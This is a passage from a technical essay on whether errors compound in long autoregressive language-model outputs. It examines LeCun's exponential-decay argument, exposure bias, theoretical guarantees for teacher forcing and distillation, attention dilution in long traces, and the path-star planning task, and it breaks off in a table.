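The second model's traces look far worse, and its error rate rises along the trace. But if a single error ruins the answer, the two models get the same score. Training that eliminated the second model's tendency to make more errors after a mistake would not raise its score.

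Exposure bias, in the sense of poor performance after a mistake, can therefore lower final accuracy only where recovery was possible. The effect can still be large. In the equation for deep problems, a model that handles wrong prefixes badly has a low $c$. With an error rate of 1%, lowering $c$ from 10% to 1% reduces the chance of success after 100 steps from 91% to 57%, although the chance of a flawless trace stays at 37%.

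The distinction also limits what we can conclude from Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound on the number of wrong steps, since most mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer. If recovery is impossible, a solution with one wrong step gets the same mark as a solution with fifty.

Bachmann and Nagarajan draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same starting point. If a model is accurate on correct prefixes, a separate program could check each step, delete a wrong one and let the model try again, so that the model always continues from a correct prefix. With a perfect checker, one retry per step and independent attempts, a 1% error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Few real problems have a perfect checker, but the calculation shows that the decay comes from never deleting wrong steps, and that a model may have learned how to do a task it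 usually fails to complete.

### Correct text in an unfamiliar style

The first-error argument needs one qualification, because a prefix can be correct and still differ from anything in the training data. After "23 − 20 = 3", a model might write "which leaves us three apples in the kitchen, before the delivery", whereas every reference solution goes straight to the next sum. The model has made no mistake, but it now has to continue a kind of text that was not in its training data.

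Razied makes the stronger claim that every token a model samples takes it slightly further from human text. Another comment on the same post supports this with a calculation. If the model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, then the probability that humans would write a typical model text shrinks exponentially with length, relative to the probability that they would write a typical human text.

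The calculation does not show that the model gets worse at its task. The post's reply is that the ratio shrinks this way for almost any two sources that differ, and that what matters is whether each continuation makes sense. The ratio would also shrink for two competent mathematicians with different writing habits.

But if an unfamiliar style does raise the error rate, exposure bias can also cause the first error. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% after correct steps from the reference and 1.5% after correct steps of its own. The higher rate lowers its chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 37% to 22%. Training on the model's own correct prefixes might help with this, but training on wrong prefixes would not. Bachmann and Nagarajan's derivation rules out this problem by assuming that each problem has only one correct response, so any correct prefix matches the reference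 token for token.

A test of this version of exposure bias would have to compare correct prefixes from the two sources. The measurement by Arora and colleagues does not make that comparison, because the text their GPT-2 wrote included repetitive and mistaken passages as well as sound ones.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: errors are independent, the error rate is the same at every position, and the model cannot recover from an error.

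LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The argument can hold without this assumption. Each $e_t$ is conditional on the earlier steps, so the product of the terms $(1-e_t)$ is exact even if the errors depend on one another. Success approaches zero as the trace grows if these rates stay above some fixed level, which can be tested by scoring each step.

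The formula's prediction depends more on the assumption of equal error rates, but problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.1% per step on half its problems and 1.9% on the other half, which averages 1%. If one error is fatal, it solves 53% of problems with 100 steps, compared with 37% at a uniform rate of 1%. With 500 steps it solves 30%, compared with less than 1%. The model fails early on most of the hard problems but still solves many of the easy ones, so overall success falls much more slowly than the formula predicts from the average rate.

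Whether recovery is possible depends partly on what counts as an error. LeCun defines an error as a token that leaves the tree of correct answers. If that tree includes answers that go wrong and then correct themselves, writing "23 − 20 = 4" doesn't leave it, and $e$ covers only mistakes the model can never repair. Recovery then doesn't contradict the formula, but $e$ may be tiny and can't be measured by counting visible slips. If $e$ counts every slip, it is easy to measure, but the formula is wrong whenever the model recovers.

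Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made this objection in the discussion of the LessWrong post. When a model corrects itself in a chain of thought, the probability of error rises and then falls, but in LeCun's formula it can only rise. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication problems of a size they had not seen in training, and 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers, so it is weak evidence of deliberate correction, but it does show that models can reach right answers despite errors in their working.

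Miranda proposes to test which of two models better fits data on success at different output lengths. The first is LeCun's formula. The second is a process that moves between a sound state and a faulty one, with some chance of returning to the sound state at each step, and is essentially the equation that Dziri and colleagues had already analysed. The two differ most on long outputs, where LeCun's formula falls to zero and the other levels off. Miranda's post reports no results from this test.

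### A few decisive tokens

Another reply is that most tokens carry almost no risk. In "23 − 20 = 3", the equals sign is nearly certain once the model has written the subtraction, and the real chances to go wrong are the choice to subtract and the result. Supporters of this view estimate that only 5 to 10% of tokens are decisive. If an output of $n$ tokens has $k$ decisive ones with error rate $e_k$, and the rest have a much lower rate $e_0$, the chance of a flawless output is

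$$(1-e_k)^k\,(1-e_0)^{n-k}$$

Suppose 50 tokens in a 1,000-token output are decisive and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 950 have a rate of one in 100,000. The chance of a flawless output is then about 60%. LeCun's formula with $e = 0.01$ gives almost zero, which is far too pessimistic because it applies the error rate of the decisive tokens to the whole text.

But the gain comes from the lower average error rate, not from clustering itself. If the same average risk were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, the chance of a flawless output would still be 60%. That chance also still decays exponentially with length if decisive tokens make up a fixed share of the text. With 100 decisive tokens in 2,000, it falls to 36%. The decay almost disappears only if the number of decisive tokens stops growing as the text gets longer. With 50 in 2,000, the chance is 59%. This may hold for an essay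 whose main choices come early, but a calculation with twice as many sums has twice as many results to get right.

The two-rate formula is an argument that combines findings from other research, including measurements that concern related questions. Llama-3, for instance, places 96% of its attention (the weight it gives to earlier tokens when predicting the next) on about 1,000 tokens out of 100,000. This shows which parts of a long text the model draws on, but a model could draw on very few tokens and still make mistakes anywhere. Supporters also point to a winning entry in a mathematics contest for AI systems, which chose among candidate solutions by comparing short summaries. They infer that errors must lie in a few important places, because otherwise the summaries would not contain enough information to choose well. But a summary that preserves the method and final answer could be enough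 even if errors were spread evenly through the full solutions. Direct support would require measuring error rates separately for decisive and ordinary tokens on correct prefixes, and counting the decisive tokens as traces get longer.

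## The case that ordinary training does not amplify errors

Sceptics accept that prefixes differ between training and use, but they doubt that the difference does much harm. They cite experiments in which models continued their own text almost as well as human text. They also argue mathematically that, under certain conditions, teacher forcing on complete traces keeps the chance of failure from growing with length, however badly the model behaves after a mistake. The most doubtful condition is that the model can copy its teacher exactly.

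### Swapping the prefix

A simple test of exposure bias is to replace the model's own prefix with a human one and see how much the continuation improves. He and colleagues did this with a 16-layer transformer that they had trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Each trial began with 20 tokens from a real article. Then came a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, which was either more of the article or text the model had written. The model wrote another 20 tokens, and the researchers scored only those. Their main measure, EB-M, is a ratio:

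$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score of continuations after human prefixes}}{\text{score of continuations after the model's own prefixes}}$$

If errors accumulate, the ratio should be above 1 and rise with the length of the prefix. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model human prefixes with the words in random order, and put the score after those in the denominator. With BLEU as the score, the results were:

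| Prefix length in tokens | Human prefix against the model's own | Human prefix against shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.059 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 1.070 |
| 40 | 1.003 | 1.082 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 1.093 |
| 60 | 1.001 | 1.102 |

The values in the middle column differ from 1 by no more than the variation between runs. Four other scores gave ratios between 0.999 and 1.008. Only one, a measure of variety, showed any sign of growth, from 1.002 to 1.008. The last column shows that the test can detect a bad prefix, and that a longer bad prefix does more damage.

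The model also recovered from damaged text. The longer it wrote after a shuffled prefix before scoring began, the less the shuffling degraded the scored text. Recovery here means returning to normal prose, which is easier than repairing a wrong step in a calculation. The researchers suggest that this ability to recover offsets any drift in the model's own output.

Human judges largely agreed. Crowd workers rated continuations of 60-token prefixes on a scale of 0 to 5. Quality averaged 3.61 after human-written prefixes and 3.59 after model-written ones, while consistency with the preceding text averaged 3.93 and 3.80, respectively. The consistency gap was about the same at every prefix length, and some of it reflects the lower quality of the model-written prefixes.

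BLEU doesn't measure whether a continuation fits its prefix, so He's group also compared next-token predictions. This required the correct probabilities, which are unknown for human text. The group therefore trained a 4-layer model on text generated by a 16-layer model. The small model's predictions were at most 3% further from the large model's when the small model had generated the prefix than when the large model had, with no upward trend. With shuffled prefixes, they were almost 90% further away.

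If drift is slow, He's result is compatible with the 39% excess error that Arora and colleagues found in sampled GPT-2 text, though the two seem to conflict. The prefixes in He's experiment may have been too short to reveal the drift. The 39% figure is for 512 tokens, and a straight line from zero to that point passes through about 5% at 60 tokens. Arora's measure also has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the average, whereas the distances in He's experiment are bounded.

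### Why prose forgives errors

In one sample, the model continued its own text about Frank Headlam, an air force officer. It wrote that he flew jets and Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war, as chief flying instructor at "Moth City". The sentence is fluent and almost certainly false. BLEU does not measure whether a statement is true, and the crowd workers rated grammar, information and logic without checking facts.

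A test of this kind can miss errors in a calculation. After "23 − 20 = 4", the line "4 + 6 = 10" is fluent and consistent with what came before, so the test would detect no harm even though the answer is wrong. A false sentence also does less damage in a biography, where the next sentence seldom depends on it, than in the cafeteria problem, where the last line depends entirely on one digit. He and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their test, which a model could easily pass by ignoring its prefix altogether.

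An error does more damage in a calculation than in open-ended prose such as a biography, but the model also has more information to correct it with, because the question stays in the prefix. Schmidt points out that in tasks such as translation, a model depends less on its own earlier words because it can still see the source sentence. He therefore recommends studying exposure bias in text with no source. By the same logic, a model that has written "23 − 20 = 4" can still see that the cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20.

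### A failure to generalise

Schmidt argues that critics of teacher forcing judge models by a standard they don't state. Suppose a model writes two sentences that aren't in the test data, one good and one nonsense. Likelihood on the test data penalises both in the same way, because any probability the model gives to either is probability it doesn't give to the test sentences. People who complain about exposure bias object to the nonsense, so they have some other measure of quality in mind. Schmidt describes exposure bias as a failure to generalise, as judged by that other measure.

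If Schmidt is right, scheduled sampling and similar remedies work as regularisation, which stops a model from relying too closely on the exact contexts in its training set. He notes that papers on these methods also report better likelihood on held-out human text. Every prefix in that text is correct, so handling flawed prefixes better can't explain the gain.

He and colleagues question whether teacher forcing is biased at all. Minimising the teacher-forcing loss, they point out, is equivalent to minimising

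$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{data}}(y)}{P_\theta(y)}\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities over real texts $y$. $P_\theta$ is the distribution of texts the model writes on its own, so teacher forcing already pushes that distribution towards the data.

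They add that it would be odd for such training to produce severe exposure bias. Their example is a language of two-letter words in which A and B are equally common as first letters. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and predicts the second letter badly after A but perfectly after B. Its average error is 0.2 after real first letters and 0.36 after its own, a ratio of 1.8. But a model that has learned so well what follows B has probably seen many words that start with B, so it should start with B more often. Teacher forcing makes a model most accurate after common prefixes, which it will also write most often.

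This argument works for common prefixes but not for prefixes that contain a slip. Some kind of slip is common in long traces, but any particular one, such as "23 − 20 = 4", is rare in the training text. If a model gives 5% of its probability to slips at some point, its loss there is about 0.05 higher than if it gave them none. A low loss therefore limits how often a model slips, but not what it does after a slip.

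### A guarantee that does not depend on length

Limiting how often the model departs from the training demonstrations may be enough to keep errors from compounding. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which for text is teacher forcing, can have a performance guarantee that doesn't worsen as the task gets longer.

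The simplest case shows why. Suppose the expert always writes the same trace for a given problem, and training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of models that are equally predictable. One of these models is an exact copy of the expert. Training picks any model that reproduces all $n$ example traces. Let $\rho$ be the share of problems on which a model would depart from the expert's trace at any point. Such a model fits all the examples with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. With $|\Pi|$ models to choose from, the chance that any model this bad fits all the examples is at most $|\Pi|e^{-\rho n}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives

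$$\rho = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million models, 10,000 traces and $\delta$ = 1%, the trained model departs from the expert on at most 0.18% of problems. The formula does not include the number of steps, $T$. A model can go wrong at more steps in a longer trace, but a longer training trace also tests it at more steps.

This result is consistent with LeCun's formula, because the per-step error rate can fall as traces get longer. A model that departs from 0.18% of traces has an error rate of about 0.0018% per step if the traces have 100 steps, and 0.00018% if they have 1,000. But the guarantee only applies if the model trains on traces as long as those it will write, so it does not cover a model that learns from 100-step traces and then writes 1,000 steps.

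The older quadratic bound has two factors of $T$, one for the chance of departing from the expert and one for the number of later steps that may go wrong. Foster's group instead count whole traces that contain any departure. The chance of a departure is the same whether the expert writes the trace and the model predicts each step, or the model writes it and the expert predicts each step, because the two traces are identical up to the first departure. Errors on the expert's text therefore measure how often the model will depart from the expert in its own text, with no extra factor of $T$. The proof allows for the worst possible outcome after the first departure, so it holds even for a model that never recovers from a mistake.

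Real models assign probabilities, so the general theorem needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions over whole traces are. It uses the squared Hellinger distance. If the expert writes trace $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the model writes it with probability $q(y)$, then

$$D^2 = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no traces in common. When the expert always writes one trace and the model writes that trace 99% of the time, $D^2$ is about 0.01, so for a predictable expert it is close to the share of departures. With probability at least $1-\delta$, training achieves

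$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Let $R$ be the largest total reward a trace can earn, which is 1 for a problem marked right or wrong. If the expert is predictable, the model's average reward is at most $4RD^2$ below the expert's, or about 1.5 percentage points in the example above. The guarantee is weaker for a teacher model that samples its output, because such a teacher is not predictable. The loss of accuracy can then be as large as $D$, about 6 points here, but it still doesn't grow with length.

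The guarantee depends on how the task awards marks and on whether the model uses the same parameters at every step. With a predictable expert, the bound on lost reward grows as follows:

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One mark for the whole trace | No growth | In proportion to $T$ |
| One mark for each step | In proportion to $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |

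Transformers use the same parameters at every position, and most mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer, so the top left cell applies. The quadratic growth predicted by the older theory appears only in the bottom right cell.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy other networks of the same design, so that an exact copy was possible. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, the amount by which the copy performed worse than the original did not grow with episode length. In the Atari game it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data.

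The result was different in the one test with text, where the copy had to close a string of three kinds of brackets in the right order. It failed more often as the number of missing brackets rose. The researchers attribute this to the task becoming harder to learn, and the size of the expert's weights, their rough measure of complexity, also grew with length. That explanation fits the theory, in which the set of models must get larger as the task gets harder. But of their four tasks, this one most resembles reasoning, because one wrong symbol makes the whole string invalid. The experiment measured only the share of valid strings, so it can't show whether the copy made more errors when continuing its own prefixes than when continuing the expert's.

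### The value of being able to recover

The theory also changes the case for interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner on the learner's own path. The benefit of these methods depends on the recoverability parameter, $\mu$, which is the quantity $u$ from the analysis by Ross and colleagues in terms of reward: the most that one wrong move can cost if the expert then takes over. Apart from constants, the two guarantees for a predictable expert are

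$$\text{teacher forcing: } \frac{R\ln|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DAgger: } \frac{\mu T\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

Slips in a reasoning trace are usually easy to correct, which suggests a small $\mu$. But $\mu$ is the maximum over all steps, and a wrong final answer can't be corrected once it is submitted. If the problem carries a single mark, then $\mu$ and $R$ are both 1, and DAgger's guarantee is $T$ times worse than that of plain teacher forcing. These are upper limits, so DAgger may still do better in practice. However, Foster and colleagues proved that on some simple tasks with a mark for each step and $\mu$ = 1, every method must lose at least an amount proportional to $T/n$, even if it can query an expert. Recoverability alone therefore does not give interactive training an advantage on long tasks.

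DAgger, in which the expert shows the learner what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, can still have advantages unrelated to the length of the task. In one example, the task has only two steps. The expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the right second move is easy to learn, whatever the first one was. A learner that sees only the expert's traces has to master the complicated pattern. With DAgger, it can make a clumsy first move and learn how to correct it. Similarly, a student model may never reproduce a teacher's elegant opening to a proof, but it could learn how to finish from an opening of its own.

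### When the student cannot copy the teacher

All of these guarantees assume that some model in the class matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that without this assumption, length matters again. Suppose the best model in the class is at a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the teacher. On some tasks, next-token training still picks a model whose squared distance is at least of the order of

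$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon^2 T)$$

even with unlimited data. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and the traces have 1,000 tokens, the squared distance can reach about 0.1, although a model a thousand times closer was available.

A simplified version of their example shows how this happens. A teacher writes 100-token solutions to three kinds of problem. Rare problems make up 0.1% of the total, medium problems 23%, and easy problems the rest. Training can produce only two students:

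- Student A copies the teacher perfectly except on rare problems, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 10%.
- Student B copies the teacher perfectly except on medium problems, where it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems failed | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Loss on each problem of the kind it fails | 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230 | ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 |
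| Average loss over all problems | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Next-token training selects B, which fails 46 times as often as A. The loss adds up A's poor predictions over all 100 tokens of a rare solution, although a solution can fail only once. In longer solutions, A's loss would be higher while its failure rate stayed at 0.1%, so training could select a model that fails even more often than B.

Rohatgi and colleagues call this error amplification, but it differs from exposure bias because neither student's earlier mistakes cause it to make more. B makes its only error on the first token, after a correct prefix. The harm grows with length because the worse student has the lower training loss, and teaching B to handle flawed prefixes would not change that.

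The harm is also bounded. If the teacher's probability for a token is never more than $W$ times the student's, next-token training multiplies the smallest possible squared distance by at most about $T \ln W$, where $T$ is the sequence length. This bound grows roughly linearly with length, and it holds if the developer trains several models on separate data and chooses carefully among them.

Changing the loss doesn't remove the factor of $T$. Rohatgi's group proved that the factor affects any method that settles its predictions one step at a time, including every loss that is a sum over tokens when each step has its own parameters. The result also covers some interactive methods, so training on a model's own output doesn't automatically remove the factor. One example is Forward, an early algorithm that trains a separate predictor for each step on the situations that the earlier predictors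 lead to.

This second theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because transformers share their parameters across steps and because the smallest possible squared distance in the proof's example is $2^{-T}$. For 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The paper leaves open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor.

In principle, a developer could avoid error amplification by comparing models on whole traces instead of single tokens. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator does this, and its error stays within a constant multiple of the best possible, but it takes far too much computation. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast algorithm can come close to that result in general, even for models much simpler than transformers. A compromise is to learn the text in blocks of $K$ tokens. For simple models with two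 possible tokens, this reduces the amplification factor to $T/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

Whether length matters also depends on how one measures the gap between student and teacher. Foster and colleagues showed that their guarantee still holds under misspecification if the gap is small in χ²-divergence, which becomes enormous when a model gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes. By that measure B is the better student, with a divergence of about 0.06, while A's is extremely large. The two results therefore don't conflict. Next-token training finds a student that is good by this measure, but that student may not be the one that solves the most problems.

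### Small students and real transformers

Rohatgi's group give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a typical case of misspecification. Because every token counts towards the loss, next-token training might use the student's limited capacity to predict the teacher's phrasing, at the expense of the few sums that decide the answer. This would fit the finding by Luo and colleagues that small models picked up the habit of re-checking while their arithmetic got worse. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a similar result, in which small students did worse with long traces from strong teachers than with simpler methods that used no teacher. But limited capacity could cause such results even if the training loss ranked the students correctly.

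The theorems are hard to apply to real transformers because nobody knows how large the misspecification is. The experiment in which a 4-layer model learned from a 16-layer one is encouraging. The student was much worse than the teacher on real text, with a perplexity of 84 against 24, yet its predictions were no worse relative to the teacher's after 60 tokens of its own text than after 20. This rules out rapid drift over short passages of prose, but it doesn't test the effect that Rohatgi's group describe, which concerns whole texts and the choice between imperfect models.

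The guarantee for well-specified models is also of little use for estimating the size of the error. For simple linear models with $d$ parameters, the upper bound on $D^2$ is roughly $d/n$. The same formula would give a bound of over 2,000 for a transformer with half a billion parameters and 220,000 training traces, even though $D^2$ can never exceed 2. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how errors change with length than how many there will be.

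Even that prediction assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simple linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, the procedure behind most neural network training. The trained model's quality depended on length, but rescaling the training updates removed this dependence. The rescaling loosely resembles Adam, a standard training algorithm for transformers, so the practical problem may be small.

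They also showed that some measures of error grow with length even when the model remains useful. In a graph-reasoning task, the total KL divergence from the training distribution rose in proportion to length. But the share of correct traces that the model gave far too little probability did not rise, so drawing several samples and keeping the best one still worked. This is another reason not to treat a growing total of token errors as a sign that long traces fail more often.

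Mistakes in the teacher's own traces also complicate the case. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Sriraman and colleagues about an expert who makes random errors. To do as well as the expert would without those errors, a learner that only sees recorded traces may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with trace length. An on-policy learner needs far fewer if it knows how the errors arise. Because reasoning traces often contain mistakes, this may be the best theoretical argument for on-policy training on them, but developers rarely know enough about the pattern of a teacher's mistakes to meet that condition.

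On-policy distillation also has weaknesses. Di and colleagues show that when a student is trained to match several teachers at once, the objective can favour a wrong opening over a right one. The objective gives most weight to texts that have high probability under all the teachers. If the teachers' predictions differ after the right opening but match after the wrong one, the right opening loses a little weight with every further token. The same can happen with a single teacher if training also keeps the student close to its original version, which then acts as a second teacher.

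Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, found that on-policy distillation lowered accuracy in all eight of their configurations when students practised only on competition problems they couldn't yet solve. Meanwhile, the students' token predictions moved closer to the teacher's. A token-level loss can therefore improve as the answers get worse, even when the student generates the prefixes.

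*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the prefixes separately from other training choices. On-policy prefixes sometimes helped students on harder tasks, but the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence, which determines whether the average runs over the teacher's text or the student's, explained much more of the variation in results. This supports the sceptics' view that the source of the prefix matters less than critics of teacher forcing suppose. However, the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the traces at most 2,000 tokens. If misspecification is the problem, it should do the most harm in much longer traces.

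## The case that long contexts and unlearned plans are the cause

Two problems could make a model fail on long traces even if it coped well with its own mistakes, and neither depends on whether the model wrote the prefix itself. The model may lose track of earlier results as the text grows, so that its error rate rises even when everything it has written is correct. Or it may never have learned from teacher forcing how to choose the first step of a plan, so that it goes wrong before there is any mistake to build on.

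### An error rate that grows with depth

A transformer retrieves earlier results through attention. For each new token, every attention head (one of many lookup units in each layer) divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. To write "3 + 6 = 9" in the cafeteria problem, the model has to give a good share of that weight to the 3 on the line above. In a long trace, the same total is split among many more tokens, and the one that matters may get too little.

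Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that this dilution makes errors more likely with every step. In their model, the chance of an error at step $d$, if all earlier steps are correct, is

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is a baseline error rate and $\gamma/L$ is how much the rate rises with each step. $L$ is the number of steps over which attention stays usable, but the data determine only the ratio $\gamma/L$. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted baseline is 2% and the fitted rise is 0.1 percentage points per step, so the rate reaches 5% at step 30.

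Adding up these rates over $m$ steps gives a limit on the chance of a flawless trace:

$$P(\text{no errors in } m \text{ steps}) \le \exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\,m(m+1)}{2L}\right)$$

The second term in the exponent grows with the square of the length. At 30 steps, the two terms are about 0.60 and 0.45 for GPT-4o, which limits success to 35%. A constant error rate of 2% would give a limit of 55%. With the rising rate, success falls to 50% at about 22 steps instead of 35.

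The main test was a sorting puzzle. The model has to turn one list of numbers into another by swapping neighbouring numbers, and it writes out the list after each swap. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and lengths ranged from 1 to 60. Guo and colleagues ran twelve models, the newest of which, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025. Accuracy fell to 50% at 19 swaps for the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and at 31 for the strongest, o3-mini. Reasoning models reached that point at slightly greater lengths than most of the others. DeepSeek-R1 reached it at 29 swaps, and Llama-3.3-70B, which has no reasoning training, at 28.

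On puzzles of more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42% by themselves and 76 to 94% when they could call a program that finds the answer. In smaller tests on tasks such as tracing code and finding software bugs, the 50% success point was in a similar range.

### What the accuracy curves can show

The 50% points don't establish that the error rate rises, because a constant rate of 3.1% would also put GPT-4o's at 22 steps. The evidence is in the shape of the curve. The last two columns below give the predicted accuracy at the middle of each range:

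| Swaps needed | GPT-4o's accuracy | Constant error rate of 3.1% | 2%, rising 0.1 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 84% | 88% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 61% | 65% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 45% | 43% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 33% | 26% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 24% | 14% |
| 51–60 | 6.6% | 17% | 7% |

The rising rate fits closely, which is expected because its parameters were estimated from these data. But no constant rate fits well, and a statistical test on the 5,000 individual puzzles also rejected one. A mixture of easy and hard puzzles of the same length can't explain the steep fall either, because it would slow the decline.

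Other factors could also produce such a curve. The longer puzzles used longer lists, up to 16 numbers instead of 8, so each step may have been harder. Some long answers may have hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. Accuracy would also fall this way if models sometimes recover from a wrong step but do so less often in long traces. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the parameters from the overall accuracy curve and did not measure how often a step goes wrong after a correct prefix. Their formula therefore describes the decline but does not show that it happens on correct prefixes, which is where attention dilution and exposure bias differ.

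The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The researchers measured attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$. In Llama-3.3-70B it averaged about 4.2 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 18 tokens, and rose by 0.023 bits per step. After 30 more steps, the weight would be spread over the equivalent of about 30 tokens.

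This is an increase of about 0.55% per step, whereas GPT-4o's error rate rises by 5% of its baseline per step. Entropy therefore accounts for only about 11% of that rise. The other 89% would have to come from a loss of attention weight on the tokens that hold the current list, which nobody measured. The comparison also combines another model's attention with GPT-4o's errors, because GPT-4o's internals aren't public.

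Attention entropy and accuracy were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.68 to −0.74 in five models. But entropy rises with the number of steps and accuracy falls with it, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Some of the rise in entropy is also automatic, since attention in a longer text has more tokens to spread over.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, have stronger evidence because they tested the effect of changing the attention. They first estimated how much each step in a trace influenced later ones by multiplying each attention weight by how much a small change in it would affect the model's loss. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the early layers drew mostly on the current step and its neighbours. In the later layers of these traces, the influence of the reasoning faded faster than in correct traces, and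 the final summary relied mainly on itself and the last few steps.

They then intervened while the models were writing. In the early layers, they set a minimum share of attention for the question and earlier steps. In the later layers, they carried a small average of each step's internal values into the next. Without retraining, accuracy rose for all five reasoning models they tested, and it rose most on competition problems that need long traces.

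This suggests that weak links to earlier text cause some failures, but it doesn't show which ones. A model that refers back to the question more often might avoid a first error, or it might recover from an error it has already made, such as "23 − 20 = 4". In the second case, the intervention would be reducing the harm that exposure bias is supposed to cause.

### Errors that follow errors

One finding in *The Deterministic Horizon* fits the paper's main explanation poorly. The models made an error on 8.9% of steps that followed an error, compared with 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. Lines that inherit a wrong list can't all be counted as errors here, because the rate after an error would then be close to 100%.

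Depth alone would make the error rate higher after an error than after a correct step, because steps that follow errors tend to come late in a trace, where errors are more common. With GPT-4o's fitted parameters and traces of 60 steps, however, depth would make the rate only about 12% higher. The measured rate after an error is almost three times the rate after a correct step.

The finding doesn't affect the formula for flawless traces, but it suggests that something besides depth affects the error rate. The cause may be self-conditioning, in which errors in a model's context make it err more often. The comparison doesn't rule out that some puzzles could also simply be harder than others, so that the model makes more errors throughout them.

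### Can fine-tuning rule out exposure bias?

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest-possible solutions, each showing the correct list after every swap. They reasoned that if the model's only problem was a lack of suitable training, its score on long puzzles should rise by at least 5 percentage points. On puzzles of more than 20 swaps, its score rose from 18.4% to 19.3%. They take this as a sign that the architecture limits how well the model can do.

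The experiment can't rule out exposure bias, because the fine-tuning was teacher-forced and gave the model no practice at continuing after a mistake. The gain was 6.2 points on puzzles of up to 10 swaps and 0.2 points on those of more than 40. Exposure bias could also explain this difference, because the model often makes no mistakes on short puzzles. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on its own flawed traces, with the correct next swap supplied at each step, and check whether the gain on long puzzles was still so small.

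The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. According to the paper, training can lower the baseline $\epsilon_0$ but not the rise per step. A lower baseline should help long puzzles proportionally more, because it applies at every step. A reduction large enough to explain the gain on the shortest puzzles would have raised accuracy at 25 swaps from 28% to about 38%, but the model reached only 29%. Perhaps the training mainly fixed faults that occur once per answer, such as a badly formatted solution. The experiment also used one small model and 5,000 examples, and the paper acknowledges that the training set may have been too small.

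### A plan that teacher forcing does not teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a different failure, in which training leaves the model unable to make the right first move. They designed the path-star task to isolate it. The task uses a graph with several arms of equal length that begin at the same start node. The model is given the connections in random order, the start node, and a target at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the start node to the target.

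Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The start is 4, the target is 7, and the connections are

2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6, 1→3, 8→2, 4→9, 5→10

Three arms leave node 4, through nodes 8, 5 and 9. The easy way to find the right one is to work back from the target, node 7. It follows 2, which follows 8, which follows 4, so the answer is 4 8 2 7. The node numbers are arbitrary and change with every example, so the model can't memorise paths.

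Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct answer so far and predicts the next node:

| Answer so far | Next node | Simplest rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 |
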